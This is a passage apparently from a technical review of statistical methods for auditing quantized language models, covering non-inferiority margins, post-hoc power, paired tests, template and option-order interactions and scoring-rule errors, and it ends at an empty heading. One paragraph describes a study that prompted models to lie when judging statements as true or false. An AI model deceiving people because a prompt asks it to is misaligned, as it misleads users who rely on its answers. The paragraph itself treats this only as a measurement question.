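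*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) sets a margin of 3 points, or about 16 of 542 tasks, for programming models. It justifies this margin by the gain of at least 5.2 points from moving from a model with 3 billion weights to one with 7 billion. A loss below the margin is therefore smaller than the gain from choosing the larger model. The study also reports that its main verdicts hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. This check is worth copying because results can fall very close to the threshold. In a non-inferiority test of a common 4-bit format, corrected for testing several model sizes, the p-values were 0.051, below 0.001 and 0.051 for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Only the 3-billion-weight model passes at the 5% level. The other two narrowly miss, which does not show that they are degraded.

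*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends basing the margin on a service agreement, an energy budget or a known noise floor rather than a round number. The noise floor is a sensible minimum. When Kübler and colleagues moved an unquantized model to different hardware, its pooled accuracy on their full suite changed by 0.14 points, so a margin of 0.1 points would be smaller than the difference from changing the graphics card.

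For the 405-billion-weight Llama-3.1, the speed benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons requires entries in the main division to reach 99% of the 16-bit reference accuracy. On a test where the baseline scores 70%, this allows a loss of 0.7 points. To show non-inferiority at that margin with a discordance rate of 10%, an auditor would need about 12,600 items, even if the quantized build had lost no accuracy.

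*Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the non-inferiority margin and the effect an ordinary trial is designed to detect should both be the smallest difference that matters. An auditor who would be alarmed by a proven loss of three points therefore can't consistently treat a loss of five as acceptable. When the sample is small, auditors may be tempted to choose whatever margin they can meet. With 100 items that is about eight points, and few people would call a build negligibly worse if it might have lost seven.

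The auditor must also declare the margin before seeing the results. In the running example the upper limit is 5.9 points, so an auditor who looked first and then announced a six-point margin would pass the build. Any build passes if the margin is wide enough, so the 5% error rate no longer holds when the auditor picks the margin to fit the results. An auditor who does set the margin late should tell readers. *JudgeSense* discloses that its threshold was set after the results for its first model were in, and so describes the threshold as declared but not preregistered.

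An auditor can avoid the choice by reporting the smallest margin that the data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, reports this margin instead of a pass or fail. In the running example it is 5.9 points, which readers can compare with the loss they would tolerate. This margin is the confidence limit, so it is valid as long as the error rate was fixed at 5% beforehand. An auditor who also wants to choose the error rate after seeing the data needs different tools. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) builds them from e-values, measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

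### Power calculated after the audit

An auditor who gets a null result may try to check whether the audit was large enough by calculating its power from the loss it observed. Hoenig and Heisey found articles recommending such calculations in 19 journals, and showed that this "observed power" adds nothing to the p-value, because for a given test each p-value corresponds to exactly one value of observed power. A result right at the 5% threshold has an observed power of about 50%, and in ordinary tests of this kind less significant results have less. A null result in such a test therefore never has high observed power, so an auditor cannot use observed power to show that the audit was large enough.

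In the running example, the observed loss is a third of a standard error, which gives an observed power of about 6%. An audit of 100,000 items with the same discordance rate and an observed loss of 0.03 points would have the same observed power, because that loss is also a third of a standard error. But the first audit cannot rule out a loss of nearly six points, while the second would rule out any loss above 0.2 points.

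A nonsignificant result can occur even when the loss is larger than the minimum detectable effect, so that effect is not an upper bound on the loss. Suppose 500 items yield 31 losses and 19 gains. The observed loss is 2.4 points, with a standard error of 1.41, and the two-sided test is not significant. The minimum detectable effect is 4.0 points, and the audit had an 89% chance of detecting a loss of 4.5 points. Yet the 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 5.2, so a loss of 4.5 points is still compatible with the data. The power calculation does not take into account the fairly large loss that the audit observed.

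Hoenig and Heisey add that requiring high power and a null result is a perverse test of equivalence. As an audit grows, smaller differences become significant, so a build must come closer to its baseline to be called equivalent. In the 20,000-item audit imagined earlier, the build had a significant loss of one point, so it would fail this test even though the audit rules out a loss of two points.

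These objections don't rule out every power calculation made after the data are collected. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that critics have taken a sound objection to observed power too far. An auditor who planned for a discordance rate of 5% and found 10% can reasonably recalculate the power to detect a two-point loss, since that loss size isn't taken from the observed result. The recalculated power helps explain why the audit found nothing and helps determine how large the next one should be, but the auditor still needs the interval to bound the loss.

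### Detection or equivalence

Kübler and colleagues recommend a test for degradation, while Singh recommends a test for equivalence. They agree on how to pair the data but disagree, mainly about what an auditor needs to know.

Kübler and colleagues ask whether the model got worse at all. This question suits an engineer who has rewritten part of the serving software in a way that should leave the answers unchanged, because any real loss then points to a bug and no margin is necessary. A detection test also avoids a problem with margins, since the loss in points depends on how many benchmark items are so easy or so hard that the two models always agree on them. If half the items are like this, removing them doubles the loss in points but leaves the McNemar test unchanged. A build that lost 1.5 points on the full benchmark now loses 3, which exceeds a two-point margin. A margin therefore makes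 sense only for a named benchmark.

Singh starts from vendors' claims that the loss is small, which a failure to detect one can't establish. Kübler and colleagues concede as much when they note that a model which barely passes their test may still have a small loss. The practical difference appears when each test serves as a gate for release. At a discordance rate of 10%, the share of builds that pass is:

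| Items | True loss | "No significant difference" (two-sided, 5%) | Non-inferior at a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 95% | 16% |
| 100 | 2 points | 90% | 5% |
| 1,000 | none | 95% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 48% | 5% |
| 20,000 | none | 95% | over 99% |
| 20,000 | 1 point | under 1% | over 99% |
| 20,000 | 2 points | under 1% | 5% |

If a build passes whenever the detection test finds no significant degradation, a vendor who wants a pass should run as few items as possible. With the non-inferiority test, running fewer items makes a good build less likely to pass, and a build whose true loss equals the margin never has more than a 5% chance of passing. The detection test also becomes too strict in very large audits, where it rejects nearly every build with a one-point loss, even though the buyer had declared that loss acceptable. Most audits of quantized models are meant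 to support the claim that a build is good enough to ship, and Singh's approach is the right one for that claim.

An auditor can run both tests on the same data. Shieh points out that both may reject their null hypotheses, or only one, or neither. Both reject in the 20,000-item audit, and neither rejects at a two-point margin in the hundred-item audit with five losses and four gains. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports cases where neither rejects as "no difference detected" and never counts them as equivalent. An auditor should also report the bound, as Zhang and Yang (2026) do in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by stating the size of effect that their equivalence tests exclude for their null results. For this build, the auditor would report that no difference was detected on 100 items and that a loss of up to about six points was not excluded.

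## Controlled audits with 500 and with 25,000 items

Two studies from 2026 compared quantized models with their baselines under controlled conditions. Zhuang and colleagues used 500 items per benchmark, and Kübler and colleagues used a suite of 25,282 items. In both studies, working 4-bit builds lost less than two points on average, but only the larger study could distinguish such losses from chance.

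### A pilot with 500 items per benchmark

Zhuang and colleagues took four models released in 2022 and 2023, with between 2.7 and 7 billion weights, and ran each at 16 bits and in NF4. They used MMLU and three other multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Easy (school science questions), WinoGrande (which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to) and HellaSwag (which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage). From each benchmark they drew five random splits of 100 items, with no overlap. Apart from a separate three-template study on MMLU, they used one template throughout. Accuracy changed as follows, in points:

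| Model | MMLU | ARC-Easy | WinoGrande | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | −1.4 | +1.0 | −3.2 | −0.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

One item in 500 is 0.2 points, so these differences amount to a few answers. Llama-2 lost a net two items on ARC-Easy, and the largest change, for OPT on WinoGrande, is 16 items. Four of the comparisons had little room for a loss because the OPT and Pythia baselines score between 24% and 27% on MMLU and ARC-Easy, where guessing among four options gives about 25%.

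Zhuang and colleagues leave open whether OPT's loss of 3.2 points is real. They compare it with the minimum detectable effect for 500 items, which is 4.0 points at a discordance rate of 10% and 2.8 points at 5%. However, an observed loss is significant once it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 2.8 points at a discordance rate of 10%, so OPT's loss is significant even at that rate, with a p-value of 2.4%. But it is also the largest of 16 changes, and 16 independent tests of harmless builds would give at least one p-value that low about a third of the time. At a discordance rate of 5%, the p-value would be 0.14%, and chance would be a poor explanation even for the largest of 16 changes. The conclusion therefore depends on the discordance rate, which Zhuang and colleagues had to assume because they did not keep the result for each item.

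Perplexity on the text of the questions rose in 15 of the 16 comparisons, so quantization evidently made the models slightly worse at predicting text. But perplexity doesn't measure how many answers changed. In the one exception, OPT on MMLU, perplexity fell while accuracy dropped by 1.4 points.

For each combination of model, benchmark and precision, Zhuang and colleagues compared the standard deviation of the scores from the five splits with the sampling noise expected for 100 items, √(p(1 − p)/100), which is between 4 and 5 points here. The two figures were within 1.5 points of each other in 25 of 32 cases. Random sampling alone would produce only about 20 such cases, because five scores give a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The splits therefore show no sign of noise beyond ordinary sampling. The largest excess was for OPT in NF4 on MMLU, with 7.3 points against an expected 4.3.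 Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the mix of subjects differed from split to split.

The pilot also introduces a reliability index, the observed loss divided by the standard deviation across splits. For OPT on WinoGrande, the index is only 0.76, although the loss is 2.3 times its standard error at a discordance rate of 10%. The spread between splits is a poor standard for judging a paired loss, and Zhuang and colleagues call the index merely descriptive.

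They conclude that they cannot tell whether the population effect is small or the samples were too small to detect it. This is right for each comparison taken alone, but the losses of the two 7-billion-weight models form a pattern worth examining.

### Eight losses out of eight

Llama-2 and Mistral each lost accuracy on all four benchmarks. If gains and losses were equally likely, eight losses in eight independent comparisons would occur once in 256 times, which gives the sign test a p-value of 0.0039. This overstates the evidence, as Zhuang and colleagues warn, because the four results for each model come from a single set of rounded weights and so are not independent. If each model's results always moved together, there would be only two independent comparisons, and both would be losses a quarter of the time.

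These eight comparisons were also chosen after the results were known. Both this group and the two smaller models had a net loss of 25 items in 4,000 evaluations, or 0.625 percentage points. The smaller models seem to show no pattern only because three of their eight comparisons were gains.

Pooling the 7-billion-weight models gives a better test than counting signs, because it takes the size of each loss into account:

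at ρ = 5%: standard error = √(0.05/4,000) = 0.35 points, z = 0.625/0.35 = 1.77

at ρ = 10%: standard error = √(0.10/4,000) = 0.50 points, z = 0.625/0.50 = 1.25

The two-sided p-values are 7.7% and 21%. The loss would be significant only if fewer than about 4% of the items were discordant. These figures are somewhat generous, because both quantized models answered the same 2,000 questions and may get the same ones wrong.

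The pooled data are more useful for setting an upper limit on the loss. At a discordance rate of 10%, the one-sided 95% limit is 0.625 + 1.645 × 0.50 = 1.4 points, and at 20% it is 1.8 points. On the usual assumptions, the average loss of these two models over these four benchmarks is therefore below two points. At a discordance rate of 10%, none of the eight comparisons could rule out a two-point loss on its own.

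Those assumptions are doubtful because the eight losses are too similar. With 500 items each and a discordance rate of 5%, sampling alone should give them a standard deviation of about one point, but it is 0.17 points. For sampling noise to be that small, only about 0.14% of the items could be discordant, which is impossible because a loss of 0.4 points requires at least 0.4%. A common cause in the weights could give all eight comparisons the same true loss, but it would not remove the sampling noise around it. Zhuang and colleagues mention the models' base accuracy and quirks of the implementation as possible reasons for the uniformity, but nobody can check these explanations without the per-item results.

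### A case study with 25,282 items

Kübler and colleagues kept the per-item results. The code that accompanies their study, Amazon Science's *LLM-Accuracy-Stats*, needs them as input, and the evaluation software saves them if the user adds one option to the command.

The suite has six benchmarks, and almost half of the items come from MMLU-Pro. The others are BBH (a collection of hard reasoning tasks), GPQA (graduate-level science), IFEval, MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). The main models were Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights, Llama-3.3 with 70 billion and Mistral Small 3.1 with 24 billion. Kübler and colleagues left out MATH for Llama-3.3 because a problem with reading the answers gave even the baseline a score near zero, so that model was tested on 20,282 items.

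With six benchmarks an auditor needs a way to combine the results. The 8-billion-weight Llama with its original weights and an FP8 key-value cache shows what is at stake:

| Benchmark | Items | Lost | Gained | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 5,761 | 250 | 234 | −0.28 |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| IFEval | 541 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 448 | 347 | −2.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 479 | 393 | −0.71 |
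| MuSR | 756 | 16 | 20 | +0.53 |
| All | 25,282 | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 |

Kübler and colleagues propose three tests:

- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains and applies the exact one-sided McNemar test to the totals. Here 1,241 of 2,283 discordant items are losses, and the p-value is 0.000017. Large benchmarks dominate the result.
- The max-drop test picks the benchmark with the largest loss relative to its own noise, in this case MATH at 3.6 standard errors. It then simulates all six benchmarks with fair coins and counts how often the largest loss is at least as extreme. This corrects for having picked the worst of six. The p-value is 0.0009.
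- Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each benchmark, adds up their logarithms and compares the sum with its known distribution when nothing has changed. The p-value is 0.0004.

In simulations, the pooled test was the most powerful when a loss affected every benchmark equally, and the max-drop test was the most powerful when a loss affected only one. Fisher's method came between them. Kübler and colleagues flag a build if any of the three p-values is below 5%. In the worst case, this rule flags 15% of harmless builds, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations.

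The 0.79-point loss has a paired standard error of 0.19 points. The standard error would have been 0.44 points if calculated from the two accuracies alone, and the loss would not have been significant in a two-sided test, even with 25,282 items.

### What the large audit found

Kübler and colleagues first tested changes that should make no difference. They ran the 8-billion-weight baseline a second time with the same command, and 331 items changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Of these, 328 were in MATH and three were in IFEval, the two benchmarks for which the model writes out its answer. Changing the serving software, the number of graphics cards or the type of card raised the share of changed items from 1.3% to between 2.4% and 2.8%. None of the tests flagged any of these runs, because losses and gains nearly balanced. The plain rerun, for instance, had 163 losses and 168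 gains.

On a small benchmark, such changes can look like damage. The original model scored 0.9 points lower on IFEval, a net loss of five answers, when it ran on different serving software. An auditor who rejected any build that lost half a point on any benchmark would have rejected it, even though only the serving software had changed.

For the quantized builds, leaving aside one that collapsed, the results were:

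| Model | What is quantized | Loss (points) | Discordance rate | Tests that flag it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | weights, 4 bits | 1.73 | 12.6% | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 8B | weights, 8 bits | 0.11 | 4.5% | 2 of 3 |
| Llama 8B | weights and activations, INT8 | 0.02 | 7.5% | none |
| Llama 8B | weights and activations, FP8 | −0.04 | 8.7% | none |
| Llama 8B | the same, with scales set at run time | 0.05 | 7.6% | none |
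| Llama 8B | cache, FP8 | 0.79 | 9.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral 24B | weights, 4 bits | 0.87 | 10.6% | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral 24B | weights and activations, FP8 | 0.09 | 6.8% | none |
| Llama 70B | weights and activations, INT8 | 0.61 | 4.2% | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 70B | weights and activations, FP8 | 0.20 | 3.2% | none |
| Llama 70B | cache, FP8 | 0.29 | 4.2% | 2 of 3 |

Both 4-bit builds in the table are clearly worse than their baselines, and the losses vary by benchmark. The 8-billion-weight Llama lost 4.0 points on MATH and 3.9 on IFEval, but only 0.4 on BBH. FP8 weights and activations did no detectable harm to any of the three models. Kübler and colleagues test only for degradation, but their standard errors also show that any loss in the unflagged builds is small on this suite, with one-sided 95% upper limits between 0.27 and 0.41 points.

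INT8 caused no visible loss in the small Llama but a clear loss in the large one. Testing only the small model would not have justified assuming that INT8 was safe for the large one.

The two tests that flagged the 8-bit build probably raised a false alarm. The build's pooled p-value is 21%, and the evidence against it comes mostly from GPQA, where it lost 17 items and gained four. The INT8 build of the same model lost 27 GPQA items and gained 24, even though it rounds the activations as well as the weights, and it would be odd if rounding less did more damage. The flagged build's smallest p-value is 1.3%, which is not very surprising given that Kübler and colleagues tested seven builds with 8-bit weights.

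Some of the loss from the FP8 cache may come from a fault that developers have since fixed. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues report in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* that the software lost precision when it summed over a long text on H100 cards, which the case study used. On a test that asks the model to retrieve a fact from 128,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), accuracy fell from 91% to 13%. *Add two-level accumulation for SM90 FP8 FWD to mitigate long-context accuracy drops* (Kuebler, 2025) restored accuracy to 89%. The developers adopted this correction in November 2025, but the case study used an earlier version of the software. In later tests of other models on reasoning problems, the FP8 cache lowered scores by at most two points. Nobody has reported rerunning the six benchmarks with the corrected software, so it is unclear how much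 of the 0.79-point loss remains.

The tests did not flag an FP8 cache for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. That audit had only about 230 problems, although the model answered each one 24 times. It easily detected a seven-point loss when Kübler and colleagues limited the length of text the model could handle. With the FP8 cache, the observed loss was 0.16 points, and the p-value implies a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so the data are also compatible with a loss of 0.79 points, like the one in the small Llama.

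### The build that collapsed

The 4-bit build of the 70-billion-parameter Llama fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, it scored 11%, about what guessing would give. On IFEval it fell from 89% to 13%.

The weights were apparently fine. When Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the same checkpoint in different serving software, the loss was much smaller, and they attribute the collapse to a bug in vLLM, the program that had served the model. Red Hat's model card, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2024), reports an average of 77.5 on seven tests, against 77.9 for the baseline. Red Hat also used vLLM, so the bug must depend on the version or the settings.

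### How often a small audit would find these losses

The case study makes it possible to calculate what a smaller audit would have found. Suppose an auditor draws n items at random from the same suite and runs a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the true loss and discordance rate are those that Kübler and colleagues observed, the chance of detecting the loss is

power = Φ(δ × √(n/ρ) − 1.645)

For the FP8 cache in the small Llama and 500 items, δ × √(n/ρ) is 0.0079 × √(500/0.0903) = 0.59, and Φ(0.59 − 1.645) is about 15%. For the five builds with the clearest losses, again without the collapsed one, the formula gives:

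| Build | Loss (points) | 100 items | 500 items | 5,000 items | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12% | 29% | 96% | 2,600 |
| Mistral 24B, 4-bit weights | 0.87 | 8% | 15% | 59% | 8,800 |
| Llama 8B, FP8 cache | 0.79 | 8% | 15% | 58% | 9,000 |
| Llama 70B, INT8 | 0.61 | 9% | 16% | 67% | 7,000 |
| Llama 70B, FP8 cache | 0.29 | 7% | 9% | 26% | 31,600 |

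The test flags 5% of harmless builds, and an audit of 100 items is barely more likely to flag most of the builds considered here. The formula also overstates the chance that a small audit detects a loss, because it relies on the normal approximation. With 100 items, the exact test would detect the small Llama's cache loss about 4% of the time and its 4-bit loss about 8% of the time. The observed losses are themselves estimates. The 90% interval for the cache loss is about 0.5 to 1.1 points, and over that range the chance of detecting it with 500 items rises from 10% to 20%.

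These figures assume a random draw from the whole suite, but most small audits use a single benchmark. The choice of benchmark can matter more than the number of items. With 500 items, an auditor would detect the 4-bit loss in the small Llama 67% of the time on MATH and 8% of the time on BBH.

The case study also supplies the discordance rates missing from the pilot. On the four benchmarks that didn't require written answers, the working 4-bit builds disagreed with their baselines on 7% to 13% of items. If the pilot's builds behaved similarly, the pooled loss of 0.625 points for Llama-2 and Mistral was between 1.1 and 1.5 standard errors, which is not significant even in a one-sided test. That loss is close to the 0.87 points lost by the 4-bit Mistral Small. If the pilot's builds did lose about that much accuracy, null results would be expected with only 500 items.

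Small audits are good at detecting collapses. A random sample of 100 items would have exposed the broken 70-billion-weight build almost every time, and a sample of 20 would have exposed it about three times in four. Such a check is worth running on every new build and after every change of serving software, since a fault in either can ruin a model whose weights are fine.

The check works only for the kinds of task it contains. The FP8 cache lowered the small Llama's score on the suite by 0.79 points, but before the correction it lowered the same model's score on retrieval from very long texts by 78 points. Ten long prompts would almost certainly have exposed that fault, which caused, at most, a loss of less than a point across 25,282 mostly much shorter prompts.

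## Experiments that vary the prompt and the scoring rule

A larger sample measures the effect of quantization more precisely, but only for the prompt template and scoring rule that the auditor chose. An auditor has to vary the template and the rule to learn whether the result holds for others.

Templates can change scores a great deal, and Zhuang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of this effect. Sclar and colleagues reported that changes in formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points. Mizrahi and colleagues measured sensitivity to templates on a large scale and called for evaluation with many prompts. An audit can still search for a two-point loss despite swings of that size, because it compares two models and much of the swing affects both.

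### Shifts and interactions

Suppose the baseline's accuracy, averaged over many templates, is A, and the build's is A − δ. Under a particular template t the two accuracies are

baseline: A + s

build: A + s − δ − g

Here s is the shift, the amount by which template t raises or lowers both models' scores. The loss under this template is the difference between the two scores, δ + g. The shift cancels, whether it is 2 points or 76, so the template affects the loss only through g, the template interaction, which is measured relative to the average template.

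The shift in scores caused by changing the template cancels only if the quantized model and the baseline run under the same template. An auditor who tests only the quantized model, and copies the baseline's score from a model card that used a different template, will attribute the whole shift to quantization.

### The variance of an effect over templates

Now suppose the auditor runs the same n items under T templates, drawn at random from the family of templates to which the claim should apply, and averages the loss over all of them. The variance of that average is

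σ_t²/T + σ_a²/n + σ_e²/(nT)

- σ_t is the standard deviation of the true loss from one template to another. It measures the size of the template interaction.
- σ_a is the standard deviation between items of the loss that an item shows on average over templates. It is large if quantization breaks the same questions however the auditor words them.
- σ_e is the standard deviation of what is left, which is specific to one item under one template. It is large if the build fails one question under the first template and a different question under the second.

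With a single template, σ_a² and σ_e² add up to the variance of a paired difference, which is approximately the discordance rate ρ. The variance of the mean difference over n items is then σ_t² + ρ/n. Adding items shrinks the second term, but the auditor cannot shrink the first with only one template.

No general value of σ_t is available, so take 1.5 points as an assumption. At a discordance rate of 10%, the 95% uncertainty in the measured loss, in points, is:

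| Items | About this template | About the average over templates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.2 | ±6.9 |
| 500 | ±2.8 | ±4.0 |
| 1,000 | ±2.0 | ±3.5 |
| 5,000 | ±0.9 | ±3.1 |
| 25,000 | ±0.4 | ±3.0 |

The template adds little to the uncertainty at 100 items, where sampling noise is much larger, but it accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty at 25,000, and the usual standard error doesn't include it. For a user who works with one other template, the uncertainty is larger still, about ±4.2 points, because that template has its own interaction. Under the same assumption, no single-template audit could show that a build with no observed loss is non-inferior over the whole template family at a two-point margin, because even with unlimited items the one-sided upper limit on the loss would be 1.645 × 1.5, or about 2.5 points.

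An audit needs only one template if deployment uses only one. A company that sorts customer messages with a single fixed prompt needs to know the loss under that prompt, so σ_t is irrelevant. But the audit must use the company's prompt, which is unlikely to be the benchmark's default. If the product uses three fixed prompts, the auditor can test all three, and σ_t is again irrelevant. A general claim that a 4-bit model "preserves accuracy" also covers prompts that users have not yet written, so the full formula applies.

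### Three templates and 50 questions

The pilot audit by Zhuang and colleagues included a small template study. They ran 50 MMLU questions under three templates, on all four models and at both precisions. For each model and precision, the gap between the best and worst template was 2 to 10 points. Subtracting the baseline's score from the build's gives the effect of quantization under each template, in points:

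| Model | Standard ("Question:") | Compact ("Q:") | Options in running text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0 | +6 | +4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| Llama-2-7B | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Mistral-7B | −2 | 0 | +2 |

Llama-2 and Mistral appear to lose accuracy under the first template and gain it under the third, but with 50 questions, each of those changes is a net difference of one answer. The 12 effects average to a gain of 0.8 points, whereas the same four builds lost an average of 0.6 points over 500 MMLU questions.

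Noise alone could produce ranges of this size, both in the scores and in the effects. For the scores, suppose that switching templates leaves a model's true accuracy unchanged but flips 15% of its answers between right and wrong. The standard error of the difference between two templates is then √(0.15/50), or 5.5 points, and the range of three scores averages about 6.6 points. The eight observed ranges average 6.5 points. A rate of 15% is realistic, because when Singh changed the evaluation settings of one unquantized model in five ways, each change altered the outcome on at least 17% of the items.

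At a discordance rate of 10%, each effect has a standard error of 4.5 points. Three independent effects would then have an average range of 7.6 points even with no interaction. The expected range is lower here because the three templates share their questions, and a question that the build newly gets wrong under every template adds nothing to the range. If half the variance is shared across templates, the expected range is 5.4 points. The observed ranges are 6, 12, 4 and 4 points, an average of 6.5. Pythia's 12 is rather high, but Pythia does no better than chance on MMLU.

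The same data give only a crude estimate of σ_t. The variance of the three effects within a model averages 16 squared points, and sampling noise alone would produce between 10 and 20. The estimate of σ_t therefore ranges from zero to 2.5 points, and having only three templates adds further uncertainty.

Zhuang and colleagues conclude from the 2-to-10-point ranges that an audit with one template "absorbs template variance" into its noise floor, and that auditors must fix the template before comparing precisions. The first claim is mostly mistaken. Those ranges describe shifts in the scores, which cancel when both models use the same template. The noise in such an audit is √(ρ/n), which has no template term. Only the interaction between template and precision remains, and it limits how far the measured loss applies to other templates without adding noise to the loss under the chosen one.

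Their advice to fix the template prevents the error of comparing scores from different templates, but an audit with one template can't detect the interaction because it has no second template to compare. They also recommend running at least three templates, with the same items at both precisions, which would yield the right data. But they propose reporting the standard deviation of the scores across templates within each precision, which again measures the shift, when an auditor should report how much the *loss* varies from template to template. They are cautious about the interaction itself and call the apparent reversals exploratory.

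### Prompts that change the instructions

A larger experiment found clear interactions, though in an outcome other than accuracy. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) tested ten models with 135 million to 12 billion weights, each in five quantized versions, under five prompts that differed in wording and in how much instruction they included. It used BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 questions about people from different social groups. Some questions give enough context to answer and others don't, and "unknown" is always one of the three options.

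The rate of biased answers, the main measure, moved in the same direction under all five prompts in only 14 of the 50 quantized configurations. The rate of answering "unknown" when the context gave the answer did so in 13, and both rates did so in 12. If each direction were a coin toss, all five would agree in about three of 50 configurations, so the direction is more consistent than chance would predict but usually not the same under all five prompts.

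We can infer little about the size of σ_t from these counts. Many of the configurations barely differ from their baselines, and a change of +0.2 points under one prompt and −0.2 under another counts as a reversal even though both changes are negligible. The extreme case, SmolLM2-1.7B with 8-bit weights and activations, is more informative. Its rate of biased answers fell by 3.1 to 32.1 points, depending on the prompt. Five draws from a normal distribution have an average range of 2.3 standard deviations, so this 29-point range suggests a σ_t of about 12 points. An auditor who used only one prompt could have reported either a minor change or a drastic one, with a small standard error in both cases.

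Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since this build's average score over the five prompts only fell from 43.3% to 42.9%. The build is also the most extreme of 50 configurations, and the outcome depends on how readily a model chooses "unknown", which instructions can easily change. A σ_t of 12 points is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a typical 4-bit build.

Instructions can also change scores without any interaction. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models with 7 to 72 billion weights to judge whether statements were true or false under 18 prompts. Six prompts told the model to be honest, six were neutral and six told it to lie. The prompts that told it to lie often overturned correct answers, while the honest and neutral prompts gave stable results.

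Fu and colleagues report that deceptive prompts destabilized the 16-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit models alike. This is a shift common to all three models, so it doesn't support their conclusion that quantization "introduces noticeable susceptibility to prompt framing". To show an interaction between quantization and prompt framing, they would need to find that a deceptive prompt lowers a quantized build's accuracy more than the baseline's, by a margin larger than noise. They publish the results for individual prompts only as charts and do not report this comparison.

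### The order of the options

Multiple-choice templates also fix the order of the options, and small models often favor a position regardless of which option is there. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested whether quantization makes this bias worse. They simulated round-to-nearest quantization on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights and presented each of 1,200 questions from four benchmarks with its options in eight different orders. Every option appeared equally often in each position, A to D.

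At 4 bits, the smaller model changed its answer between two orders 64% of the time, up from 42% at 16 bits. But any model that gets worse will also become less consistent. Khan and colleagues therefore compared it with an accuracy-matched reference, which takes the 16-bit model's answers and replaces a share r of them with random guesses, until accuracy falls to that of the 4-bit model:

r = (49.4 − 35.1) / (49.4 − 25) = 59%

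Guessing would score 25. This reference would change its answer 69% of the time, more often than the 4-bit model did. The pattern was the same for the larger model, with 39% for the reference and 34% for the 4-bit version. The loss of accuracy is therefore enough to explain the extra inconsistency. The test is weak, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, because real errors tend to repeat from one order to the next and random guesses do not.

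Position preference here is the share of answers that would have to move to another position to make the four positions equally common. It rose from 15% to 53% for the smaller model and from 7% to 12% for the larger, while the reference predicts 6% for both. Rounding may not be the specific cause, since random noise of the same strength also produced position preferences, which varied widely between draws.

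A changed preference of this kind is a template interaction, and it can reverse the result of an audit. The 4-bit version of the smaller model put 78% of its answers in position A, so it would score at least about 78% on a benchmark where the correct answer always comes first. The 16-bit model would score no more than about 70% on that benchmark, because its accuracy averaged 49% and varied by 28 points with the position of the correct answer. The audit would report a gain for the 4-bit version, even though it lost 14 points.

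The measured loss also depends on how the auditor combines the orders. When Khan and colleagues averaged the probabilities from four orders before choosing an answer, the smaller model's 4-bit loss fell from 14.3 points to 7.0, because averaging cancels the bias toward certain answer positions. The 14.3-point loss applies to a user who asks each question once, and the 7.0-point loss to one who asks it four times with the options rearranged. Losses this large come from applying the crudest rounding method to very small models. Working 4-bit builds of larger models lose far less, which leaves less room for either effect.

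### When the scoring rule makes errors

Scoring rules can also interact with quantization. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) model this interaction by treating the measured change as the true change plus a change in the error of the instrument, the procedure that turns a model's output into a score. They introduce this decomposition for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model refused a request, but it applies equally to right and wrong answers.

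Let π be the true share of right answers, s the share of right answers that the rule marks right, and c the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. The measured accuracy is

sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

With subscript 1 for the baseline and 2 for the build, the measured change in accuracy is

(s₁ + c₁ − 1)(π₂ − π₁) + (s₂ − s₁)π₂ − (c₂ − c₁)(1 − π₂)

If the scoring rule makes the same errors for both models, only the first term remains. For any rule better than chance, this term can shrink the true change but can't create one or reverse its sign. The other two terms appear when the rule treats the two models differently, and they can create an apparent change where there is none or reverse the sign of a true one.

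The answer-extraction example from Singh shows how much a measured score can depend on the scoring rule. The two rules gave GSM8K scores of 56.6% and 23.2%. Suppose 56.6% is the true accuracy and the stricter rule's only fault is that it misses right answers. It then recognizes 41% of them (23.2/56.6). If it recognizes the same share of the quantized build's right answers, a true loss of two points will appear as 0.8 points, and an auditor is less likely to detect it. But if quantization slightly changes how the model lays out its answers, so that the rule recognizes only 36% of the right ones, the measured score falls by 2.8 points with no loss of mathematical ability.

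This second case is hypothetical. Singh changed the scoring rule on a single unquantized model, which shows that the score shifts but not whether the measured effect of quantization would change. The experiment with five changes of settings has the same limit. The changes altered between 0.84 and 1.59 times as many items as quantization did, but much of that may cancel out if an auditor applies the same settings to both the quantized and unquantized models.

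### Two ways to score the same questions

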